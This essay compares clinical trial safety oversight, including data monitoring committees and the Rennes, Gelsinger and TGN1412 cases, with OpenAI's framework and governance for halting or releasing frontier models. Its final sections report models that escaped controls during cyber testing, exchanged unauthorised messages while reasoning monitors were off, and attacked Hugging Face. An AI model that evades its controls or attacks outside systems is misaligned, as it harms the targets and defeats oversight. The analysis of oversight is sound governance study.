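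FDA recommends an independent DMC, or another suitable independent body, for all of them. It should review every serious adverse event in real time and meet periodically to consider the evidence as a whole. It should also assess each group for safety and for signs that the drug is not working. This is much closer to a safety team's daily work than what DMCs do in large trials, where CTTI recommends that they not routinely review individual events.

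In smaller trials, the sponsor may consider a safety assessment committee within its own organisation, with or without outsiders. This applies if no more than 90 people take part in dose finding and no more than 200 in all the later groups combined, so up to 290 patients could take a new drug with only company employees on the safety committee. The people who assess safety must have no other role in running the trial. An ordinary dose-escalation committee would not qualify, because the medical monitor and the investigators help run the trial. A sponsor could keep them for decisions about dose, but it would need other people for the separate safety assessment.

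Industry would like more latitude in early trials. PhRMA told FDA that the 2024 draft guidance seemed to be written for late trials. It argued that the sponsor's study team must see the data throughout an exploratory trial, so an independent statistician may be unnecessary. That is reasonable for a small trial in which everyone knows which treatment each patient received. It is less convincing when an expansion cohort may provide the main evidence for approval, as happened with avapritinib, because a sponsor that sees the results as they arrive can decide which groups to enlarge and when to stop collecting data.

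The draft moves towards wider use of DMCs. Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that it drops the 2006 wording against using them in early trials.

### What members and sponsors report

CTTI ran a survey and six focus groups before its 2015 meeting. The survey's 143 respondents were 76 DMC members, 52 sponsors and 15 people who worked at statistical centres. The focus groups had another 42 participants, including patient advocates and representatives of the FDA and ethics committees.

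Committee members reported that they could work independently, with little contact with the sponsor once the charter was final. Sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations, which is encouraging, but most recommendations are to continue as planned, and sponsors are usually happy to accept those. A better test would count only recommendations to stop or make a costly change.

Only six of the 72 members who answered a question about training had received any. An untrained member may not know that a DMC can ask for another analysis or refuse a restrictive charter, and may rely on the sponsor to explain what is normal. Members and sponsors also gave different accounts of whether contracts covered pay for unscheduled meetings. A member who wants to meet about a sudden run of deaths should not have to wonder whether the meeting is paid.

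*Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports later interviews with 22 members in Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK, which found a similar lack of training. Many of the members also felt that recruitment was somewhat exclusive. If sponsors keep choosing from a small group, members have a reason to stay on good terms with them even when nobody applies pressure. Neither study shows how often this affects a decision, and both may have missed people whom sponsors stopped inviting.

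### VIGOR and the chair's ties to Merck

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. As Merck hoped, the trial showed that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds. But in November 1999 the DMC learned that 79 people on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. By the earlier formula for groups of equal size, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors.

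The members let the trial continue. In December the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib, and they again voted to continue but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart and circulation results. One argument for continuing was that naproxen might have been protecting people's hearts, as aspirin does, and without a placebo group nobody could tell.

Documents from later lawsuits showed that the chair had signed a consulting contract with Merck shortly before the trial ended in 2000, and that his family owned more than $70,000 of its shares. There is no evidence that these interests changed his judgement, and an independent chair might have reached the same decision. But they gave outsiders a reason to doubt a decision that was already hard to defend. The FDA's later advice against ongoing financial relationships would have ruled out both the shares and the contract.

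The data monitoring committee's request for a cardiovascular analysis may have mattered more than its vote to continue the VIGOR trial. Merck stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach events, so the published article left out three heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. The full count was 20 on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. The committee had asked for the right analysis but depended on Merck to do it. A separate statistical group could have analysed all the events to the same date. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the risk.

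### LIGHT and the published interim results

The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug made by Orexigen, raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in about 8,900 overweight or obese people. The FDA wanted early evidence that the drug did not double the risk, so the trial included an analysis after a quarter of the planned events. Orexigen received the results for its FDA application, on the understanding that they would remain confidential.

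The drug appeared to reduce the risk by 41%. Orexigen used the finding in a patent application and disclosed it in a securities filing in March 2015, while the trial was still running. The next 25% of events suggested that the drug increased the risk.

| | Placebo | Naltrexone-bupropion |
|---|---|---|
| First 94 events | 59 | 35 |
| Next 98 events | 43 | 55 |
| Total | 102 | 90 |

The combined difference was less than one standard error. By then, doctors and patients had heard that the drug protected the heart, and participants who thought they were on placebo had a reason to leave. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it early, and Orexigen agreed. Fleming and colleagues call the case a serious breach that spread misleading results and made the trial impossible to complete.

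Closed sessions and a separate statistician could not have prevented this, because the results had left the DMC by an approved route. FDA's 2006 guidance already described a better method, in which a sponsor with a compelling need for interim results submits written questions, preferably ones with yes-or-no answers. Most of Orexigen's staff needed to know only whether the analysis had ruled out a doubling of risk, and a "yes" would have given them nothing to patent.

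### The AstraZeneca dispute

The DMC that objected to AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement in March 2021 was unusually independent of the company. The US National Institutes of Health had organised it to oversee several government-supported vaccine trials, so its members did not owe their places to AstraZeneca. They could also write to the health agencies directly.

AstraZeneca based its figure of 79% efficacy on 141 cases of COVID-19 recorded up to 17 February. The data monitoring committee had seen newer data and wrote that efficacy might be between 69% and 74%. The company's updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases, fell between its original figure and the committee's range. The correction was small, and the public dispute may have reduced trust in a useful vaccine.

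Few DMCs could act this way. Fleming and colleagues point out that members usually sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the trial. They ask what members should do if a sponsor misleads the public, and mention mediation as one possibility. The specialists at the CTTI meeting agreed that a DMC should contact FDA only with the sponsor's permission, a rule under which AstraZeneca could have refused permission.

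### What the sponsor still controls

These protections do not help if an event never reaches the database. CTTI recommends that the trial's data centre send results to the DMC's statisticians on a regular schedule, so that the sponsor cannot withhold everything until just before a meeting. But the data centre may also work for the sponsor, and DMC members do not normally visit hospitals to compare the database with patients' records. They depend on the same monitors and electronic forms that left serious events out of some committees' listings in British phase I trials.

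In most trials, the sponsor also decides whether to have a DMC. Between 2007 and 2013, 25% of industry-sponsored phase 2 and 3 trials had one, compared with 50% of those with other sponsors, according to figures presented at the CTTI meeting. Some of the gap may arise because industry runs many short studies of drugs that treat symptoms.

If a sponsor rejects its DMC's advice, CTTI recommends that the sponsor send the advice and its reasons for rejecting it to the regulators and ethics committees, which can then act for themselves. This relies on the sponsor to report a dispute to which it is a party. Some specialists in 2015 worried that regulators might never hear of such disputes, while others feared that a DMC that could contact FDA directly would do so before the sponsor could respond. A charter could address both concerns by giving the sponsor a few days to reply and then letting the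 DMC send its recommendation directly to FDA.

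## Trials in which the halt came too late

Even an independent committee can act only on results that reach it in time. In Philadelphia in 1999, London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016, participants in early-phase trials died or were badly injured before anyone stopped the dosing. Regulators had allowed all three trials to begin.

### The step to 50 mg in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Biotrial, a French contract research organisation, ran the trial and supplied the investigators. After the accident, the French health minister sent in two government inspectors, D'Autume and Duhamel, who used interviews, medical files and trial records to reconstruct the decisions in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016).

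In July 2015 Biotrial began giving single doses to cohorts of eight, six on the drug and two on placebo. The dose rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg without a serious adverse event. From October, further cohorts took the drug once a day for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg. The 20 mg cohort finished on 18 December, and the next started taking 50 mg on 6 January 2016.

Under the protocol, Bial and Biotrial decided on each increase jointly. Before the step to 50 mg, they had the 20 mg cohort's safety results but not its drug levels, which the protocol expressly allowed. Their latest drug levels after repeated doses came from the 10 mg cohort, in which daily exposure had risen over ten days to about 1.7 times its first-day level. On that basis, 50 mg a day would expose people to about as much drug as a single dose of 85 mg, which was below the 100 mg an earlier cohort had tolerated.

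The inspectors thought the increase to 50 mg was too large. The dose had doubled three times and then rose 2.5-fold, but they would have expected the increases to get smaller. The drug probably blocked the enzyme completely at doses below 10 mg, so 50 mg was probably at least five times the dose needed for its full effect. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, the researchers had not consulted data on the drug's effects in the body before raising the dose. David Webb, then president of the British Pharmacological Society, said they were "flying blind" and called this negligent.

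The missing drug levels may matter less than they appear to. Bial's reply, which d'Autume and Duhamel published, includes the results that arrived later. Between 10 and 20 mg, exposure roughly doubled with the dose, and the drug built up no faster. A committee that had waited for these figures would probably have found them reassuring. An expert committee set up by ANSM, the French medicines regulator, suspected that the drug began to accumulate disproportionately at around 40 mg. Bial disputed this, and the inspectors could not settle the question. If the experts were right, only a smaller step could have revealed the problem.

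The stopping rule was also weak. Escalation had to stop if at least four of the eight people in a cohort had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. Since two of the eight took placebo, a reaction caused only by the drug had to affect at least four of the six people who took it. The protocol included no instructions for a serious event, such as a hospitalization, or for when to stop dosing within a cohort.

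ANSM and the ethics committee both approved the protocol without questioning the escalation plan. ANSM's assessor described the repeated-dose part as a simpler design with nothing particular to note. The ethics committee asked Biotrial to resubmit the information sheets for the later parts once it knew the doses, but Biotrial declined because the schedule was very tight. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug protocols that this committee handled between 2013 and 2015, and the committee's website had directed would-be volunteers to the company. The inspectors found nothing illegal in this, but they thought such familiarity could make the committee less vigilant.

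### The morning of 11 January

The first participant fell ill on a Sunday, his fifth day on 50 mg.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, about 18:30 | Other participants alert a member of staff to his condition |
| 20:23 | Biotrial's on-call investigator asks for his transfer to Rennes University Hospital |
| 20:40 | The investigator informs the doctor who will give the next morning's doses |
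| Monday, 05:12 | He scores 14 out of 15 on the Glasgow scale of consciousness |
| 07:30 | The hospital calls the neurology resident back |
| 08:00 | Biotrial begins giving the other seven participants their sixth dose |
| About 09:00 | A Biotrial doctor telephones the hospital for news |
| 09:56 | His score has fallen to 8 |
| Afternoon | Biotrial finds out that he was on the drug, and agrees with Bial to suspend dosing |

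Seven people took a dose that morning, and five of them received the drug. The doctor in charge could have delayed the doses while someone telephoned the hospital, less than a kilometre away. Biotrial's letter transferring the patient there had mentioned a possible link with the drug, and Biotrial's night doctor had refused to take him back. But staff told the inspectors that they had expected him to return, that the hospital had not called and that nobody had thought to ask. The inspectors found no written procedure at Biotrial for such a situation. Nobody told the other participants about his condition, so they could not reconsider whether to continue.

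Biotrial had sent a summary of the protocol to the hospital's intensive care unit in July, but the emergency doctors who received the patient did not have it.

The other five people on the drug went into hospital between Wednesday and Friday. Four had serious neurological problems and one had no symptoms. The first patient died on 17 January. He had not received a sixth dose, so the failure to halt dosing on Monday could not have caused his death. Nobody knows whether the extra dose made the others worse. ANSM received formal notice on Thursday 14 January, three days after the suspension.

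### The replies from Biotrial and Bial

Biotrial told the inspectors that no rule required an investigator to seek news of a hospitalised participant before continuing, and that the hospital doctors had a duty to keep it informed. It also argued that no significant new medical information existed at 08:00. The timeline only partly supports this, because although the patient's sharp decline appears in the record after the doses, the hospital had already called back the neurology resident, and a telephone call would have revealed that. The inspectors answered that an investigator's duty to protect participants includes asking about their condition.

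Biotrial defended its late notification by describing the suspension as a precaution rather than a safety measure, and by citing the seven-day limit for reporting serious unexpected reactions. The inspectors considered the delay a major failing, though they acknowledged that the French rules were vague.

In AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016), which covered the interim findings, Biotrial denied that the alleged failings had caused the injuries. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action* reports that the company later objected to the inquiry itself, saying the inspectors had denied it a proper chance to respond and had tried to exert pressure. According to CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine's statement, disagrees with IGAS*, Biotrial received the final report only as the minister's press conference was ending, although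 journalists already had it.

Bial defended the dose by arguing that nobody had shown a warning sign at up to 20 mg a day, and that the single dose had also risen 2.5-fold, from 40 to 100 mg, without trouble. However, some participants on 10 mg had had headaches and disturbed vision. These symptoms were mild and did not recur at 20 mg. The inspectors did not think the symptoms should have halted the trial, but said they should have led to closer neurological monitoring.

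Bial also stressed that its choice of dose broke no regulation. The inspectors agreed, but still held both companies responsible for choosing the dose without enough caution. The cause of the accident remains uncertain. ANSM's *FAAH inhibitors CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016) identifies the most probable cause as some action of the molecule itself beyond blocking FAAH.

### What changed after Rennes

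On 1 March 2016 the French authorities issued a circular that requires the immediate suspension of a first-in-human trial if a serious adverse event puts a participant in hospital. The sponsor must also notify the regulator without delay. This rule would have stopped the Monday doses without anyone having to judge what caused the event.

D'Autume and Duhamel then considered who should decide to lift such a suspension. Leaving it to the regulator would be safest but slow. The sponsor and investigator could lift it themselves, provided they documented their reasons and told the regulator at once. A third option was to require an independent committee's agreement first. The inspectors preferred to leave the decision to the sponsor and investigator, because they doubted that a committee could act quickly when, for example, a participant had simply been in a road accident. This keeps trials moving,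 but it lets the people with the most to gain from a restart make the initial decision.

The French health ministry adopted all 19 of the inquiry's recommendations, including a 24-hour telephone line at the regulator and further work on when early trials need an independent committee. The minister gave Biotrial a month to produce an action plan or lose its authorisation for phase I trials. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government noted that the inspectors had not thought the failings justified an immediate suspension.

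The accident also led the European Medicines Agency to revise its first-in-human guideline, which now covers protocols that combine single and repeated doses, as the Rennes trial did. The revised guideline calls for a stop after one serious reaction that is possibly related to the drug. This would have applied on the Sunday evening, because Biotrial's doctors had already accepted that a link was possible.

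### Jesse Gelsinger and the rule for liver toxicity

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia properly. He controlled it with medicines and a low-protein diet. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. He suffered a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

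He was the 18th participant, in the last of six cohorts. The dose had risen 300-fold over the trial, from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Unlike the Rennes protocol, this one had a strict stopping rule, under which a single grade III (severe) toxicity should have halted the trial.

FDA concluded after Gelsinger's death that earlier participants had shown liver toxicity of that grade and that the researchers had continued the trial. The MHRA Inspectorate notes that the sponsor had not reported earlier patients' serious side effects to FDA. FDA could have imposed a clinical hold, but it needed those reports to know there was a reason to. It also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level before the infusion was above the limit for taking part, and that the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a similar virus.

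James Wilson directed the institute that ran the trial. He had also founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. He owned about 30% of Genovo, and the university also held shares. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's stake was worth about $13.5 million. The consent form mentioned these interests, and Wilson did not treat the participants himself. Nobody has shown that money kept the trial going, and researchers who had spent years on a treatment might have continued even if they owned no shares. But people with both financial and professional interests in the trial were applying its stopping rule.

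In January 2000 FDA halted all of the institute's human gene-therapy trials. Five years later, the university and a Washington children's hospital that had taken part paid just over $1 million in total to settle a civil case. The US Justice Department alleged that the toxicities should have ended the trial, and that reports to FDA, NIH and the ethics committees had misrepresented the findings. The institutions and researchers did not admit wrongdoing.

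Late reporting was common in the field. When NIH reminded researchers of their reporting duties after the death, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events in trials using the same type of virus, only 39 of which they had properly reported before. In March 2000, FDA and NIH announced that sponsors of gene-therapy trials would have to submit their monitoring plans. That June, NIH issued a wider requirement for written monitoring plans in early trials.

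### TGN1412 and the ten-minute interval

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. In its first human trial, on 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received the drug and two received a placebo. Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) report in *Sentinel Dosing* that the infusions began ten minutes apart, a common practice at the time. At that pace, the eighth man's infusion would have begun 70 minutes after the first. One of the men on placebo remembered a faster schedule, with all six infusions of the drug given within 20 minutes.

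The doctors who treated the men later reported that all six reacted within 90 minutes of their own dose, so most or all of the others had received the drug by the time the first man's symptoms were clear. All six survived but had memory difficulties two years later, and one lost parts of his fingers.

A dose-escalation committee could not have helped, because this was the first cohort and there were no human results to review. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when the company chose the dose and the interval, and the MHRA and an ethics committee accepted them.

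The starting dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram was 500 times lower than one that monkeys had tolerated, but Bonate and colleagues point out that it was enough to occupy nearly all of the receptors the drug was designed to activate. The MHRA found no errors in how the drug was made or given and called the reaction unpredictable. Bonate and colleagues write that most experts disagree and regard the reaction as the likely result of an overdose.

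An expert group appointed by the UK government recommended dosing people one at a time and observing each for an appropriate period before dosing the next. It also recommended cautious starting doses for high-risk drugs. Sponsors of such drugs now often base the first dose on the lowest dose likely to have a measurable biological effect, rather than on the highest dose that animals tolerated. The European Medicines Agency published its first guideline on these trials in 2007, and the MHRA launched its accreditation scheme for phase I units the same year.

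Bonate and colleagues doubt that sentinel dosing, with one man treated a day ahead of the other five, would have helped in Rennes, where the first symptoms came on the fifth day. The first man would have fallen ill when the others had already taken four doses. Having one participant complete the whole ten-day course first would have been a better test, since five of the six people on the drug became seriously ill.

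### Which failures a more independent committee could have prevented

| Cause | Where it occurred | Would a more independent committee have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No time to review | London: the first cohort's infusions | No |
| Information not passed on | Rennes: the patient's condition overnight. Philadelphia: toxicities that FDA did not hear about promptly | Not in Rennes. In Philadelphia, only with direct access to the results |
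| A rule not applied | Philadelphia: the halt for grade III toxicity | Probably |
| A judgement that proved wrong | Rennes: the step to 50 mg. London: the starting dose and interval | Possibly, with the right expertise |

The Gelsinger trial is the strongest case for independence. The rule was clear and the toxicities had appeared in earlier participants, so outsiders who saw the liver results would have had little to interpret and nothing to lose by stopping. But a committee that relied on the researchers' own summaries might have learned no more than the FDA did.

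A committee would have been almost useless on the Monday morning in Rennes. D'Autume and Duhamel concluded that getting an independent opinion in time would have been practically impossible. There had been more than ten hours to telephone the hospital, but no one had instructions to do so. An automatic suspension requires no meeting, so it is the better remedy whenever the next dose is only hours away.

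The step to 50 mg is harder to assess. The inspectors thought an independent committee could make it easier to lengthen the gap between cohorts, and members with no stake in Bial's schedule might well have waited for the 20 mg results. Those results would not have given them a reason to stop. They might have chosen a smaller step, but it is uncertain how much that would have helped. Bial noted that the reactions began after a total dose of 250 to 300 mg. If the total dose triggered the reactions, which nobody has established, a cohort on 30 mg a day would have reached 300 mg on its tenth day.

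The regulators and ethics committees that approved the Rennes and London protocols did not work for the sponsors, yet they accepted choices that later looked unsafe. Their main problem seems to have been not knowing what to ask, rather than a lack of freedom to ask it. Someone who understood how the drugs worked might have asked why the Rennes trial needed several times the dose that blocked the enzyme, or what would happen in London when the antibody activated nearly all of its receptors at once.

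### How often committees stop an escalation

There appears to be no published count of how often committees stop raising a dose for safety reasons. The nearest figures describe harm to participants. Bonate and colleagues cite a study of 11,028 healthy people who took drugs at a research unit owned by Pfizer. Of these, 34 had a serious adverse event. The researchers attributed 11 of the events to the drug, or about one for every 1,000 people, and none was fatal or life-threatening. That record is still compatible with a life-threatening event in about one person in 3,700, by the same calculation as for a clean cohort. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes a much lower rate from the British industry association, of about one drug-related serious event for every 5,000 people.

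Neither figure measures how often a committee intervened. A committee that stops escalation after a series of moderate symptoms may prevent a serious event, which then never enters the statistics. Another may rightly continue after a serious event unrelated to the drug. Escalation also ends for other reasons, such as reaching the planned top dose. A useful count would need the reason for every decision, including decisions to repeat or lower a dose.

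The cases in Rennes, Philadelphia and London are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. Companies and universities started 2,162 phase I trials in 2022, and a committee that stopped one of them in time would rarely have made the news. Some failures may also go unnoticed. The MHRA Inspectorate warns that in trials with seriously ill patients, the illness or other medicines can mask a new drug's toxicity.

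## How OpenAI approves or halts a model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Its nearest equivalent to raising the dose is training a more powerful model or letting more people use an existing one. The people at risk are mostly members of the public, who have not volunteered. Like its main competitors, OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and who decides whether to proceed. The first version came out in December 2023 and the latest, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025.

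### From test results to a decision

The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for three abilities that could lead to such harms: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no real precedent, for example by breaking into many well-defended computer systems on its own.

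Before a release, staff run automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best tools available, to find out the most it can do. The EMA judges a cohort by the highest exposure in any one participant for a similar reason.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. They decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, for instance by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also read a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections.

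OpenAI's leadership, like a trial sponsor, can accept or reject any of these recommendations. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee can intervene. The advisory group resembles Merck's standing committee of company staff, but it has less power than most dose-escalation committees, whose decisions usually take effect at once.

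Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible up to a point, since leaders might stop listening to a group that held up every release over a small fault. But dose reviewers start from the opposite default and keep the dose where it is if safety results are missing.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its protections if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint achieves less once the danger exists. Clinical trials have no equivalent rule, and a drug company could not justify raising its dose by pointing to a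 competitor's higher dose.

The advisory group also depends on the staff who write its reports, and their position has changed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for each type of risk all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW acknowledged that the new arrangement might work better, because people can file warnings with a central team and then ignore them. The arrangement also moves the assessors closer to the people building the product, whereas the FDA wants even an in-house safety assessment committee to have no other part in running the trial.

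### The rule for Critical models

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. This looks like a stopping rule in a trial protocol, except that OpenAI had not yet written the restart conditions. It expected to write them before any of its models came close to the Critical level.

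OpenAI had not done so by 6 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and monitored the model's other activity for dangerous actions. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI has since released the model.

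OpenAI presented its response as an application of the framework, and it did act before it was certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company improvised its controls when it needed them instead of applying an existing standard. The clinical rules support this objection, because the EMA lets a halted trial resume without an amendment only if the case meets conditions already in the protocol. OpenAI, which wanted to continue, set its own conditions for doing so after seeing the result.

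On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would update the framework. It does not appear to have published a new version since, although the framework includes a promise to review it at least once a year.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is newer than the Preparedness Framework and has more legal weight. It explains how the company meets SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and points out that it omits the commitment to stop developing Critical models. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the older framework remains the foundation and goes further than the law requires.

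The omission matters because a company can face penalties for violating the framework it files under SB 53. If the newer document is the one that applies, OpenAI's strictest stopping rule is voluntary.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, and therefore the law SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Preparedness Framework calls for protection against a misbehaving model at the High level for cyberattacks, but it describes part of that danger as arising when the model can also work alone for long periods. A company could read this to mean that only models with both abilities need the protection. The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan that the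 company follows honestly. European law holds drug companies to their own protocols too, but a regulator and an ethics committee approve the protocol first.

### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for promises about safety.

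Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's committee can order the company to take safety measures and can even block a release, including one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Delaware News (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's terms. This power makes the committee closer to an ethics committee than to a typical DMC, which cannot order a halt.

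The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That would be stronger than a power to halt, because no release could go ahead without the committee's approval. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right or explained which decisions count as safety and security. So outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a release if the committee failed to meet.

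The committee's power to stop work before a release is also unclear. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of both development and deployment, and a pause in training might count as a safety measure, but the only halt it explicitly mentions is to releases. A clinical committee with the same limit could keep a drug off the market and still be unsure whether it could stop the trial.

California obtained some means of enforcement. The attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes. Most DMCs have no comparable protection against a sponsor that rewrites their charter.

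### Overlapping boards, money and staff

After the restructuring, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, also sat on the company's board. The other committee members therefore helped direct the company they were overseeing. The FDA asks DMC members to have no other role in the trial, so a sponsor's director would not qualify.

The memorandum includes terms meant to reduce this conflict. On safety matters, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives the information the board gets, which is more access than a DMC chair normally has to a sponsor's private discussions. Directors who sit on both boards take annual training in their duties, though the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Ellen Aprill,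 a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the terms are stronger than earlier proposals but that directors on both boards would struggle not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake at about 26%, worth $130 billion, and reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion. FDA advises DMC members against owning shares in the sponsor. The foundation's directors do not personally own its shares, and the money is for charity, but a halt that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give away.

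The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy the requirement, although the memorandum refers to a "current" director and Christiano was new. OpenAI had earlier added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are notable OpenAI customers, which may create a conflict of interest.

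The committee may also lack a counterpart to a DMC's statistician. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum entitles the foundation to reasonable help from the company's employees, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides how much it needs if the two disagree. These employees would know the models well, but they would have the same conflict of interest as a statistician employed by the sponsor. If the committee wanted a test that OpenAI's staff had not thought of or preferred not to run, it would need to ask someone else.

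### The committee's record

Kolter testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and some of those requests had also caused delays. He said nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

This is better evidence of influence than a sponsor accepting advice to continue, because the company loses something by delaying. But the account comes from the committee's chair, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what was wrong with them. OpenAI might have resisted a longer delay.

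Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft, its largest investor, that a joint Deployment Safety Board would approve releases of powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4.

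In a drug trial, the equivalent would be a commercial partner giving patients a new dose before the committee had met. An EU sponsor would have seven days to report a serious breach of that kind. The public learned what had happened with Bing more than a year later, from a former employee.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many copies of the models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures.

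| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages that they should not have been able to send, but does not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server |
| 5 July | OpenAI begins to treat the matter as a security incident |
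| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber testing after repairing the server |
| A weekend in July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which later reports the attack to the police |
| About a week afterwards | OpenAI realises that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed report |

*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and one employee admitted that related incidents "have been happening for a while". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk, and that nobody told the models to target Hugging Face. It has called the incident a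 warning shot. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own findings.

The decision to resume on 7 July resembles the Monday morning in Rennes. In both cases staff had a warning and could have waited with little harm, but they continued before they knew what was wrong. France has since made the halt automatic in such cases, but OpenAI's staff had to judge how serious the warning was, and on 27 June they misjudged it.

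Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the committee could have prevented the attack only if someone had told it about the warnings in May or June. A trial protocol normally sets a deadline for such reports, such as the 24 hours in the COVID-19 vaccine trial.

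### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times over the next three months.

| When | What OpenAI paused | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Research in which a frontier model could run code or use tools to reach the internet | Task by task, after security checks |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | As each environment met the new standard |
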